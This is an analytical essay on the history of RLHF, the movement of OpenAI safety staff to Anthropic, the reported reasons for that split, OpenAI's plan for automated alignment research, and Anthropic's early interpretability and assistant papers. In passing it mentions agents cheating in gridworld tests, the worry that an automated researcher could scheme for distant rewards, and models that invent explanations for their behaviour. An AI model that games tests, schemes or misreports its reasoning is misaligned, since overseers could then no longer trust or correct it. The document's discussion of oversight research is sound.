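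Another commenter thought Habryka's total was far too high and suggested about $50 billion for the largest companies. If the extra $10 billion is right, the lower total makes the relative increase larger, at 20 percent.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the delay until somebody else did the work. Suppose that having RLHF makes AI progress a fraction $f$ faster, and that without the safety team another group would have produced an equivalent method after a delay $D$. Once that happens, progress runs at the same speed in both histories. The time by which the team brought powerful AI forward is then

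$$T = f \times D$$

If progress was 3 percent faster and the delay would have been one year, $T$ is $0.03 \times 365$, or about 11 days. A figure of 15 percent is closer to Habryka's view, because he thought money drawn in by ChatGPT would speed up the arrival of powerful AI perhaps three to five times as much as other AI spending.

| Delay until someone else did it | Progress 3% faster | Progress 15% faster |
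|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 days | 2 weeks |
| 1 year | 11 days | 8 weeks |
| 3 years | 5 weeks | 23 weeks |

Changing only the assumed delay can change the answer by a factor of twelve. Christiano's view that others were about to do the work fits near the top of the table, where his estimate of a few days is reasonable. A delay of a year or more is plausible for a complete product, since two and a half years passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT even though the separate ideas were already in circulation.

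The formula omits two effects. The true figure is smaller if investors and developers would have caught up quickly after a late start, as Christiano expected. If ChatGPT brought in competitors who would otherwise have stayed out, the faster pace would outlast the delay, making the true figure larger. The second possibility matters most to Habryka's case, because a lasting race could also make regulation harder, a harm that a count of weeks doesn't include.

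### Reinforcement learning in 2025–26

Reinforcement learning has since become central to training models that reason at length and act as agents. A 2026 lecture in the RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* divides post-training into instruction tuning, preference tuning with RLHF, and reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers. In the third, a program can check whether mathematics or code is correct, so the reward doesn't require human judgment.

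This supports Christiano's view that others would have done it. Researchers had used rewards computed by a program long before RLHF, for instance in video games, and companies had an obvious reason to apply them to language models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a reasoning model it had trained from a pretrained model using only reinforcement learning, with automatic checks and no human comparisons. That result did not require the safety team's main contribution, a reward learned from people.

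Habryka was right about the direction, however, because companies now train and sell the kind of agents he warned about, which are commercially valuable and hard to supervise. Research on human feedback may have contributed, because OpenAI's team had to build much of the infrastructure for fine-tuning large language models with reinforcement learning, and its success encouraged others to try. How much this mattered to later reasoning models is uncertain. One commenter in the 2023 discussion predicted that the real differences between reinforcement learning and imitation would appear only once developers used stronger reinforcement learning. The cheating by agents described in the gridworld section fits that prediction, although those tests don't show that the training method caused it.

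Human feedback has not become obsolete either. In slides for the same course, Lambert says that reinforcement learning in post-training gives a model richer feedback on whole responses, though he still treats imitation as a necessary foundation. That advantage counts against the idea that imitation alone would have worked nearly as well. Schulman said in 2024 that pretraining still took far more computing power than post-training, but he expected the balance to shift. The 1.8 percent figure for InstructGPT is therefore a poor guide to how much computing power companies use for such methods now.

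The benefits Christiano hoped for have partly arrived. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues successfully trained models to debate using a judge's verdicts as the reward, as the early proposals had planned. But the judge was another model, and the result came nine years after the first paper on human preferences. This result is good evidence that oversight research needs this kind of training, but much weaker evidence that safety researchers had to develop it as early as 2017.

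## Staffing records: who worked on what, and where they went

Christiano defended his team's work on human feedback as groundwork for harder problems of oversight. According to his job advertisement from autumn 2020, the seven-member Reflection team put 60 percent of its effort, or about four people's time, into those problems, which involved tasks too hard for people to evaluate. OpenAI's commercial language model service got 20 percent, or 1.4 people's time, and conceptual research and debates between people shared the remaining 20 percent.

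Much of the work was software and logistics. About 70 paid contributors, ten per team member, supplied answers and judgements. The team's software had to send questions about a book passage to several contributors, run a language model on their answers, and pass the results to someone else to evaluate. Between one and three people maintained most of this code. Christiano wrote that the team had money to hire and was short only of excellent researchers and engineers, but it planned to add just one or two people over the following months.

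Christiano was advertising for applicants, so he had a reason to stress the more ambitious projects, but later publications fit his figures. The largest share of effort led to the 2021 book summaries. The work on the commercial service took a third as much effort and led to InstructGPT, which influenced the industry far more.

### How many safety researchers left for Anthropic

After OpenAI announced Amodei's departure in December 2020, readers of a forum thread, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, tried to work out who was going with him. When Christiano left too, one of them wondered what alignment research remained at OpenAI. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI employee, partly answered this in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022), writing that apart from interpretability, the main alignment group at the time of the split was the Reflection team. Of its seven members, four were still at OpenAI in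 August 2022 and none was at Anthropic.

Stiennon and colleagues marked the team's seven members with asterisks in their 2020 paper on summarization: Nisan Stiennon, Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Daniel Ziegler, Ryan Lowe, Chelsea Voss and Christiano, the team lead. The other two authors, Dario Amodei and Alec Radford, had no asterisk.

Habryka, the forum manager, accepted that Hilton's figure was literally true but expected it to mislead people. He believed that a substantial number of people had worked at OpenAI because they cared about safety, many of them in engineering or other posts. Some left for Anthropic, some for Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, and others to work independently. Another reader listed 13 people who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, but warned that LinkedIn profiles are a poor guide to what somebody contributed and that the list did not show why anyone had left.

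Both accounts can be true because they count different people. Hilton counted those whose official job was alignment, while Habryka had in mind anyone who cared about safety, whatever their job. Tom Brown, who led the engineering of GPT-3, could belong only to Habryka's group. Dario Amodei had led OpenAI's safety team until 2018 and co-wrote the summarization paper, but by 2020 he directed research across the company, so Hilton did not count him. He was the only one of the paper's nine authors who went to Anthropic. A headcount also gives a junior engineer the same weight as the person who decides what everyone works on.

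Hilton then added a note that the figure was not meant to give a complete picture. He later said he regretted mentioning the split, because his point had been that OpenAI kept its capacity for alignment research. Altman and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had reviewed his draft. In March 2026, Hilton warned readers that the company and its leaders had a strong tendency to make misleading statements. His count of the team is still reliable, because it rests on published names and his critics accepted it.

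### Where people went

| Work at OpenAI in 2020 | Person | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection team | Paul Christiano (lead) | Left in January 2021; founded the Alignment Research Center |
| Reflection team | Ryan Lowe | Stayed; led the renamed Alignment team with Jan Leike |
| Reflection team | Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu | Stayed; worked on InstructGPT |
| Reflection team | Nisan Stiennon, Chelsea Voss, Daniel Ziegler | Probably one still at OpenAI in August 2022; none at Anthropic |
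| Clarity team | Chris Olah (lead) | Anthropic |
| Clarity team | Other members | Several still at OpenAI in August 2022, most no longer on interpretability |
| Scaling and GPT-3 | Dario Amodei (vice-president of research) | Anthropic |
| Scaling and GPT-3 | Tom Brown, Tom Henighan, Jared Kaplan (a consultant), Ben Mann, Sam McCandlish | Anthropic |
| Other technical staff | Nicholas Joseph, Kamal Ndousse | Anthropic |
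| Policy | Daniela Amodei (vice-president for safety and policy) | Anthropic |
| Policy | Jack Clark (director), Amanda Askell, Danny Hernandez | Anthropic |
| Policy | Miles Brundage | Stayed; later led policy research |

The entry for Stiennon, Voss and Ziegler is an inference. Lowe, Ouyang and Wu were apparently still at OpenAI in 2022, so Hilton's four would include one other person. The boundaries between teams were loose. Henighan, for example, was on the safety staff but worked on the scaling laws.

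The number of people who left a team is a poor guide to whether its research continued. The Reflection team lost its leader, Christiano, and two other members within two years, but OpenAI replaced him with an experienced researcher and the work continued. Several members of the Clarity team stayed, yet most interpretability research at OpenAI stopped after Olah left. The most senior people in the scaling group and the policy team left for the same new company.

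Author lists also have gaps. "Learning to summarize from human feedback" does not list Beth Barnes, who with Christiano wrote up OpenAI's debate experiments, or Daniela Amodei, who led safety and policy from May to December 2020, according to The Decoder. Engineers who maintain shared infrastructure and contractors who judge thousands of summaries may not appear on a paper either. The order of names does not always reflect contribution, as Stiennon and his co-authors put four of theirs in random order.

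Later accounts simplify people's job titles. The Decoder calls Dario Amodei OpenAI's head of safety before Anthropic, omitting his later post as vice-president of research. When the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board in 2026, it said he had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, although he took charge of the team only when Geoffrey Irving left. Titles also don't indicate why someone joined a project, since an engineer who joined the GPT-3 project to make AI safer has the same title as one who joined to make it more capable. Hilton thought, without survey data, that only a minority of OpenAI's staff would name existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable disaster, as their main reason for joining.

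In August 2022 Hilton estimated that OpenAI had roughly 100 research staff working on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. A critic in the same discussion guessed that it had about ten full-time-equivalent staff working on safety. The critic's number is lower mainly because they counted InstructGPT and WebGPT as capabilities research, a disagreement that is also part of the dispute over RLHF. Ten is still more than the seven people on the Reflection team in 2020, though the two figures cover slightly different kinds of work.

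### Irving and Leike change laboratories

Irving, the lead author of the debate proposal, had moved to DeepMind in 2019 and continued to develop the proposal there. Christiano said he would probably have left OpenAI sooner, to work on theory, if Irving's departure hadn't put him in charge of the team. He left at the end of January 2021 and started the Alignment Research Center alone. In his advertisement, he had already named the theoretical problem he thought most important, which was how human overseers could use knowledge that a model had picked up in training.

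Jan Leike joined OpenAI from DeepMind that same month. According to Wiblin's 2023 introduction of him, he had spent a short time at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute after his doctorate. He then spent four years at DeepMind, where he prototyped reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to *Jan Leike*, a short biography from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. In 2019 the Future of Life Institute described recursive reward modeling as his main area of research. He knew OpenAI's methods well, having written the 2017 paper on human preferences with Christiano, Amodei and others.

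Debate began at OpenAI and recursive reward modeling at DeepMind, and each proposal's lead author took it to the other laboratory.

By the autumn before Leike arrived, the OpenAI team was already using weaker models on short passages to help people supervise stronger ones on long passages. In 2022 Leike and his colleagues presented the team's book summaries as an example of recursive reward modeling. His arrival therefore changed the programme's name more than its content at first. The InstructGPT paper lists two team leads, Lowe from the Reflection team and Leike from DeepMind.

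### OpenAI's approach in 2022

Leike, John Schulman and Jeff Wu set out the programme in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). It had three parts: training AI systems with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate AI systems, and training them to do alignment research.

The parts on feedback and evaluation closely follow DeepMind's agenda of November 2018, in which assistants trained on human feedback help people judge harder work. Leike and his co-authors wrote that OpenAI's main direction was based on recursive reward modeling, and mentioned debate and iterated amplification as related techniques. The 2018 agenda's main illustration was an imaginary agent writing a fantasy novel, but four years later they could describe working assistants. One wrote chapter summaries to help a person judge a summary of a whole book, and another looked up web pages and quotations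 to help check facts. A third criticised a model's summaries, and people who read its criticisms found 50 percent more flaws on average. The criticisms also helped when people had deliberately written plausible but wrong summaries.

The 2018 agenda gave less attention to the third part, automated alignment research. It aimed to show that each agent in a series was aligned because an aligned agent had helped produce it. By 2022 OpenAI said that nobody knew of a solution that would keep working indefinitely as systems improved, and that finding one was probably very hard. The team therefore aimed to build a system that could do alignment research better and faster than people, and have it look for the solution. Leike called this "a more modest goal" in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*.

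The new goal relies on an assumption from 2018, when Leike and his co-authors argued that evaluating a result is often easier than producing it. In 2022 OpenAI applied this to alignment research, planning for people to spend more and more of their time reviewing ideas from AI systems. But alignment research is one of the less promising fields in which to rely on the assumption. Christiano and Yudkowsky had both studied amplification closely and argued for years without agreeing on whether it could work. If experts can't settle the value of one human proposal, they may not be able to sort good proposals from bad when a machine produces thousands.

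The 2018 requirement that aligned agents match unaligned ones in cost and performance was also dropped. Leike told Filan (2023), in *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that an automated researcher does not have to compete in a market and only has to be useful inside the laboratory, where the alternative is to hire more people. Its developers could therefore train it in ways that made it safer but less capable.

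Filan objected that a system able to do this work would have to be creative, plan ahead and understand misalignment very well, which already sounds dangerous. He also asked what would be left for such a system to solve if developers could align it. OpenAI had conceded part of this in its statement, which listed as a limitation that the weakest models able to help might already be too dangerous without proper alignment. Leike answered that the system could do small, self-contained tasks, such as reading a paper and suggesting the next experiment, and would not need long-term goals. Filan replied that choosing the next experiment depends on the whole plan. Leike thought people could describe the plan in their instructions and judge each suggestion immediately, instead of rewarding the system years later for how the research turned out.

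This gives the system less reason to scheme for distant rewards. It also means that a person must recognise a good research direction, which raises the problem of evaluation again. One critic complained that OpenAI's statement used the words "we believe" four times without explaining why anyone should believe it. Leike wrote his essay on his optimism partly to give the reasons.

In the statement, Leike, Schulman and Wu wrote that OpenAI was underinvesting in interpretability and robustness, and invited people with those skills to apply. Their point about interpretability agrees with Hilton's account of what happened after Olah left. They also warned that AI assistance could amplify subtle biases in the assistants. In 2018, all three oversight proposals had faced the same worry about accumulating errors.

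In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to work on automated alignment research with 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). He moved to Anthropic to continue working on scalable oversight and automated alignment research, according to Mobile World Live.

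### What stayed at DeepMind

At the end of 2019, Leike described three subteams in DeepMind's safety group. By the spring of 2022, when the group was recruiting, it had two technical teams on alignment. The Alignment team ran many small projects to look for new approaches, and the Scalable Alignment team, where Irving worked, tried to make the most promising approaches work on the largest models.

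By then, Irving and his colleagues had generalised debate into the principle that AI systems should criticise themselves. They planned to have an agent explain its behaviour, argue against itself when it was wrong, and cite evidence that people could check. They did not expect this to be enough. An agent might decide what to do and then invent an explanation, so its explanations also had to match its real reasoning. That reasoning might run to terabytes, too much for anyone to read without help. An agent that reasoned well in normal use could still fail in rare situations, so the team also searched for ways to make models misbehave.

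DeepMind and OpenAI were doing very similar work on language models in 2022. Both were training models to support their answers with quotations from sources, and both wanted models to point out flaws in their own work. The similarity was partly due to people who had moved between the laboratories, and partly due to the arrival of capable language models, which let researchers test ideas that Irving had once needed human debaters to study.

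The Alignment team kept more of the people behind the earlier specification research. Its members had led work on side effects, causal influence diagrams, decoupled approval and the catalogue of specification gaming. Rohin Shah, who later led AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, was also on the team. Researchers could choose their own projects if they explained how the work would reduce existential risk and persuaded a manager and enough collaborators. Over the previous year, some of them had used this freedom to move away from the older topics. They were now trying to produce examples of inner alignment failure and to build tools for understanding language models, similar to the work of Olah's group at Anthropic.

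## What participants and reporters say about the 2020–21 departures

Staffing records show that people who worked on scaling, interpretability and policy at OpenAI went to the same new company, Anthropic, but not why. The usual explanation is that its founders left over safety. That could mean they disagreed with OpenAI about research methods, thought it was releasing models carelessly, or did not trust its leaders with a dangerous technology. There is strong evidence that they distrusted the leaders, but hardly any that they disagreed about methods.

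### A friendly announcement

On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei and "a handful" of colleagues were leaving. They had told the company that their new project would probably involve less product development and more research. Altman wished them well and said he looked forward to working with them. Earlier that month, Amodei had told staff at a meeting that everyone shared the goal of safe AGI.

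OpenAI also promised to integrate research, product and safety more closely, and put Mira Murati in charge of research, product and partnerships. Murati argued that putting models into everyday products gave the company experience in deploying them safely. The departing group apparently wanted to do less of this product work, but neither side criticized the other.

According to 龙's summary of Kevin Roose's Atlantic article, Amodei's group hired lawyers and settled terms that became known as "the Divorce". The group could take some internal research documents and could recruit OpenAI staff for a few weeks, but not for a year after that. Both sides promised not to disparage each other in public, so the polite announcement is poor evidence of how they felt. Soon after Amodei announced the departures at the staff meeting, OpenAI cut Anthropic's seven founders off from the call, their email and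 their laptops.

### Where the later accounts come from

Karen Hao gave the simplest explanation in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her 2025 book *Empire of AI*. In her account, the founders disagreed fundamentally with Altman and other executives about how seriously to take the risk that AI would devastate civilization. They saw Altman's habit of telling people what they wanted to hear, which others might have seen as ordinary corporate manoeuvring, as a danger to humanity.

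Four reports in 2026 added detail. The Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished draws on interviews with current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker used Amodei's private notes, among other sources. The blogger thezvi quoted their article at length in *OpenAI #16*. Roose interviewed more than 150 people and obtained internal emails and chat messages. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, by Nolan (2026) in Fortune, draws on interviews with several former employees, who said the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and were not trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Some said personal conflict between Altman and Amodei also played a part.

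These reporters were covering a small group of people, some of whom probably spoke to more than one reporter. Two articles may therefore agree because they rely on the same person.

### Offering AGI to governments

The earliest serious dispute dates from late 2017, when Elon Musk was withdrawing from OpenAI and it needed money. According to the Journal, a policy adviser whom Amodei had hired gave a presentation on how OpenAI could help AI companies and governments coordinate. The presentation gave Greg Brockman the idea of raising money by selling AGI to the nuclear powers of the UN Security Council. Amodei thought selling it to Russia and China would be close to treason, and considered resigning.

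Five people gave Roose a harsher version, in which Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wanted governments to bid against one another. By Roose's account, the two men reasoned that states would eventually take AGI from private companies anyway, so OpenAI might as well sell it and use the money. In December 2017 Amodei emailed them that the plan would worsen an arms race, might lead to human rights abuses and would undermine OpenAI's moral legitimacy. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, told The New Yorker that Brockman wanted a "prisoner's dilemma" in which countries would find it dangerous not to pay.

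OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. Brockman has said he was not serious. But The New Yorker reported that executives had discussed the plan with at least one potential donor, and Amodei evidently took it seriously enough to protest in writing.

Reports differ on how the idea ended. According to the passage thezvi quotes, OpenAI dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. 龙 writes that it lapsed when Microsoft invested.

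Amodei sent his email three years before he left and before most of the personal quarrels, so it is good evidence that his worries were sincere. He was worried about who would control AGI and what a race for it might cause, and the email doesn't address how to train a safe system.

### Microsoft's terms and GPT-3's first customers

When Microsoft negotiated its $1 billion investment in 2019, Amodei wanted to protect the Charter's promise to assist a safer project. The New Yorker reported that he gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with keeping that promise at the top, and that Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and eventually had a colleague confirm it to Altman. As thezvi quotes him, Amodei felt that "eighty per cent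 of the charter" had been betrayed. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

Summaries of Roose's article tell the story somewhat differently. In 龙's version, Altman told Amodei that Microsoft had refused the protection he wanted, and Amodei believed that Altman had either given it up to close the deal or never asked for it, and had then lied. In 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), Altman promised to deal with the demand, failed to get it into the contract and let Amodei think it was being handled. The contract could establish Microsoft's rights but not what Altman had told Amodei. In all three versions, Amodei concluded that Altman had deceived him.

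The deal can't explain the departure by itself, because Amodei stayed for another year and a half and accepted a promotion to vice-president of research in November 2019.

The next disputes were about GPT-3. During its private test in 2020, Amodei asked Altman which customers were approved to use it. Altman sent him a list, and Amodei later said he had found a longer one that Altman had not mentioned. According to 量子位, he suspected that managers were bypassing the review process to sell the model faster. Altman also proposed giving early access to the rapper Kanye West, who was behaving erratically at the time, and Clark stopped it. Both disputes were about deployment, but the one over the list was also about trust, because Amodei objected to Altman's omission as well as to the extra customers.

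### What Amodei asked for

Before leaving, Amodei gave Altman conditions for staying, including that the safety team be able to veto new product releases. 龙 and 量子位 both report this demand in their summaries of Roose's article, and 量子位 specifies that Amodei himself would lead the team. OpenAI refused. 龙 adds that Amodei expected a refusal and hoped to force Altman to compromise, so granting the veto might not have been enough to keep him.

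According to the Journal, Amodei set different conditions when Altman came to his house to ask him to stay. He insisted on reporting directly to the board and said that he could not work with Brockman. He may well have made all these demands, each of which would have reduced the power of Altman or Altman's closest ally.

Some of Amodei's colleagues thought he was mainly after power. One told Roose that Amodei would end arguments by declaring a course of action morally right, which infuriated people outside the safety team. 凤凰网 reports that his team made many of its Slack channels and much of its code private, and that Amodei wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and handed out printed copies. Managers suspected him of using safety to take over decisions. He thought they would abandon any safety measure that got in the way of making money, and in 2019 he had warned colleagues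 by email that OpenAI's progress on safety might be temporary for this reason.

Someone who feared a reckless release and someone who wanted to run the company could both have asked for the veto, so it doesn't show which side was right. Amodei's earlier plans are slightly more informative. In 2019 he considered moving to DeepMind, where he would presumably have had less authority than at OpenAI. His colleague Jared Kaplan suggested starting a company instead.

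In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that contrasted two kinds of AI company. A market company tries to improve the world by building and selling products. A public-good company does safety research and works on the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He classed OpenAI as a market company. He thought the best mix was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market, though it is unclear whether he meant shares of money, staff or effort.

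### Credit, rank and broken promises

Some of the quarrels had little to do with safety. The Journal reported that Amodei kept Brockman off the language model project, and that Amodei's sister Daniela, who was leading it with Alec Radford, offered to step down rather than let Brockman join. Amodei then told a staff meeting that Radford did not want to work with Brockman, which mortified Radford. In 2018 Amodei was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him. In March 2020 Brockman wrote a performance review accusing Daniela of using bureaucracy to get her way, and she rebutted it point by point.

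Other personal disputes were about who would run OpenAI. In 2018 Amodei agreed to stay as long as Brockman and Sutskever were not in charge, and Altman promised that they would not be. Amodei then learned that Altman had told both men they could remove him as chief executive. All three confirmed this understanding to The New Yorker, although Brockman called it informal and Altman denied offering it in exchange for the job. People on OpenAI's side have supported few other claims in the story.

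A confrontation in early 2020 is harder to judge. Altman accused the Amodeis of plotting against him and said that a senior executive had told him so. Daniela called in the executive, who denied it, and Altman then denied having made the claim. The Journal and The New Yorker both report this version, but The New Yorker relied partly on Amodei's notes. Altman told its reporters that he remembered it differently and had accused the siblings only of "political behavior".

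Sutskever's later view is useful because he was not Amodei's ally. In 2023, as a board member, he collected about 70 pages of messages to argue that Altman and Brockman should not be running OpenAI, and the board briefly removed Altman. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* notes that an internal investigation later cleared Altman, but The New Yorker reported that the inquiry focused narrowly on possible crimes and never released a report. The messages can't confirm what happened in 2019 or 2020, but they show that distrust of Altman was not limited to people who had left for a competitor.

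### Sorting the reasons

The table groups the reasons given in each account into four kinds. Governance covers who controls the company and its technology, and deployment covers what it releases and to whom.

| Account | Governance | Deployment | Personal trust | Research direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020 | – | Less product development | – | More research, kind unspecified |
| Hao, *Gods and Demons* | – | – | Altman's conduct, including over Microsoft | – |
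| The Journal, in To Vima | Selling AGI; reporting to the board | Memo on market and public good | Conflicting promises; Brockman | Who could join the language project |
| The New Yorker, in thezvi | Selling AGI; Microsoft's power over mergers | – | Altman's denials | – |
| The Atlantic, in 龙 and 量子位 | Selling AGI; the veto | GPT-3's customers | The two lists; the Microsoft talks | – |
| Fortune, Nolan | Who should control powerful AI | – | Untrustworthy leaders | – |

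All five journalistic accounts give distrust of OpenAI's leaders as a reason for the departures, and four give governance. Two give deployment, as does OpenAI's announcement in a milder form. Hao and Nolan also give a broader reason that fits none of the columns: the founders thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking the danger seriously enough. Altman had recognised the danger, writing in 2015 that superhuman AI might wipe people out, but the founders doubted that he would let it restrain the company.

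None of the accounts describes a disagreement over which technical safety agenda was right. The dispute that the Journal reported about the language project was over who would work on it. However, when Altman told the board about Amodei's promotion in November 2019, he wrote that Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in". Altman and Amodei evidently disagreed about some of OpenAI's research, but nothing connects those projects with safety methods.

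Amodei came closest to a technical explanation in a 2023 interview with Fortune, when he said that his group had believed more strongly than most of their colleagues in making models larger and in the need for alignment work in addition. This is a difference of emphasis and doesn't imply a preference among debate, reward modeling and interpretability. The staffing records are consistent with this, since nobody on the Reflection team followed Amodei.

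Hao describes a grievance about how Altman used the research. Scaling laws, code generation and human feedback all began at OpenAI as safety projects, and all helped the company succeed commercially. Many people worried about catastrophe came to feel that he was turning their work against its purpose, though many of them reached this view only after the split.

### Hindsight and rivalry

Amodei's own explanations have varied. In December 2020 he stressed a shared goal. In 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the group had not left because of the Microsoft deal or because they disliked commercialization, and pointed out that he had helped commercialize GPT-3 himself. He said that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive, and that it was better to pursue your own with people you trust. He stressed trust and vision again in a Bloomberg interview in June 2026.

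This is hard to reconcile with 龙's summary, in which Amodei resented the decision to commercialize OpenAI, but his memo suggests both could be true. He wanted a company to be one quarter market, so he could help sell GPT-3 and still think OpenAI had become too commercial. Similarly, the Microsoft deal could have damaged his trust in Altman without being the reason he left.

By 2026 both companies had a commercial interest in how people remembered the split. The Journal reported that Anthropic's internal brand strategy presented the company as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, a claim that is more convincing if its founders left over safety. OpenAI benefits if they left because they wanted power, and some of its staff described the Amodeis to Roose in those terms. In a message to staff that year, after the two companies had clashed over military contracts, Amodei called OpenAI "mendacious"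 and said he had often seen such behaviour from Altman. Both companies declined to comment when Reuters asked about the rivalry between their chief executives, according to a Reuters story reproduced in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*. Nolan reports that Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but this describes the company's risks in 2026 and does little to explain a decision made in 2020.

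People can also remember an old disagreement as more important than it was. In early 2016, at his shared house, Amodei argued for telling the government about sensitive matters, such as how fast AI was developing, before telling the public. Brockman wanted to inform everyone. Years later, Brockman saw this conversation as an example of the basic difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. But Amodei joined OpenAI within months of the conversation, and the two stayed up late together training agents to play video games.

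Emails and memos from the time avoid this problem, but the ones that reporters describe come disproportionately from Amodei. He had begun recording occasions when he thought Altman had misled him. These notes are good evidence that he distrusted Altman before he left, but much weaker evidence that Altman lied. Altman usually replies that he does not remember, which leaves most of the specific charges unresolved. Anonymous sourcing makes them even harder to check. Readers can't tell, for example, whether the five people who described the plan to sell AGI now work for Anthropic, OpenAI or neither.

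Anthropic's founders originally planned a research laboratory of about 50 people, which matches what they had told OpenAI when they left. By November 2026 the company had more than 5,000 employees and had sold shares to the public, and this growth has made some people doubt the founders' motives. Critics at OpenAI call them hypocrites for warning about AI while speeding up the race to build it. That may be a fair criticism of what Anthropic became, but the original plan is better evidence of what its founders wanted in 2021.

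## Anthropic's first publications compared with the earlier agendas

The founders of Anthropic gave no technical reason for leaving OpenAI, so their early papers are the best evidence of which research they continued. Anthropic (2021) announced on 28 May that it had raised $124 million. It planned to make large models more reliable, develop tools for interpreting them, and build human feedback into how companies develop and use them. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) quoted the goal as "reliable, interpretable, and steerable AI systems".

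The company also listed its team's earlier research: GPT-3, circuits, the multimodal neurons in CLIP, scaling laws, a study of the growth in computing power used for AI, "Concrete Problems", and learning from human preferences. It left out debate and iterated amplification, although Amodei had co-written both proposals. Investors may have cared more about GPT-3 than about an untested proposal. But the omission also fits the staffing records, since nobody from the Reflection team joined Anthropic.

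If Anthropic inherited a line of research from OpenAI, people who had worked on it there should have led the new papers and used OpenAI's methods, and laboratories without such people should have done less of it. The case for inheritance would be weaker if unconnected groups took up the same work at the same time, or if the method or the project leaders came from elsewhere. Citations are weak evidence either way, because anyone can cite a published paper.

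### Circuits in language models

Interpretability meets most of these conditions. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (December 2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues tried to do for language models what the Clarity team had done for image classifiers. They studied transformers, the type of network used for GPT-3. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between words, with MLP layers, which process each word separately. The researchers removed the MLP layers and used models with at most two attention layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3.

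Each attention layer contains several "heads" that work in parallel. What a head adds at position $i$ in the text is

$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the model's information about the word at position $j$, and $A_{ij}$ is how strongly the head attends to that word. The weights $W_O W_V$ determine what the head copies from the word. Researchers can therefore study which words a head attends to separately from what it copies from them.

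A model with no attention layers can learn only which word tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". With one layer, it can also use earlier words to predict the next one. With two, it can form what Elhage and colleagues named an induction head. For example, when a story that has mentioned "Mrs Potts" reaches "Mrs" again, a head in the first layer has already labelled each word with the word before it, so "Potts" has the label "Mrs". A head in the second layer finds the word with that label and makes the model more likely to predict "Potts" next. The researchers tested this explanation on repeated sequences of random tokens, and the heads still found the right place without any ordinary patterns of language to help them.

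The explanation covers only a small part of a real language model. MLP layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's weights, and the team had made little progress with them. The team later found a programming error that had hidden some of the interactions between heads in the two-layer model, but correcting it did not change their account of the basic mechanism.

Olah led the project and discovered induction heads. Elhage and colleagues presented their work as a successor to the circuits research, but they had to rethink the approach because attention heads are unlike anything in the networks studied earlier. None of Olah's main collaborators on the Clarity team, Goh, Cammarata, Schubert and Petrov, was an author, though Goh and Cammarata appear in the acknowledgments. The research therefore moved to Anthropic with Olah rather than with the team as a whole. Amodei recalled that Olah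 had begun this work at Google, before OpenAI, and that Anthropic's founders decided to make it central to the new company and apply it to language models.

### A helpful, honest and harmless assistant

Anthropic's other early research began with a chatbot, described in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). The paper defines an aligned system as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. The earlier agendas had divided safety into separate problems, but Askell and her co-authors thought language models were now capable enough for researchers to work on alignment directly, by building a general assistant and seeing where it failed.

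Anthropic's simplest method was to put 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before each user's question. The assistant in these conversations was always polite and accurate. None of the conversations showed it refusing a harmful request, but when models were given this text, the larger ones still did better than the smaller ones on tests of harmlessness.

The team then compared imitation learning with learning from preferences in models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. It trained preference models, Anthropic's name for reward models, on pairs of answers. The training used the rule from the 2017 paper on human preferences, but without that paper's allowance for human raters sometimes choosing at random.

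Learning from preferences worked much better than imitation where quality is a matter of degree, as with summaries. It had little advantage where an answer is simply right or wrong, as with code that either passes its tests or fails. Habryka and Christiano disagreed over whether imitation works nearly as well as RLHF, and these results suggest that the answer depends on the task. However, the experiment measured how well models recognise good answers, not how well they write them.

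Askell and colleagues also ran into a mild version of the oversight problem. Contractors' ratings rose steadily with model size up to 13 billion weights, then barely changed at 52 billion. The researchers did not believe the two largest models were equally good. They suspected that the contractors, who had a reason to work quickly, could not tell them apart.

Four months later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described a full assistant trained with RLHF and built from models of up to 52 billion weights. Contractors talked to the models and chose between two replies at each turn. Some asked for help and picked the more helpful reply, while others tried to provoke bad behaviour ("red teaming") and picked the more harmful one.

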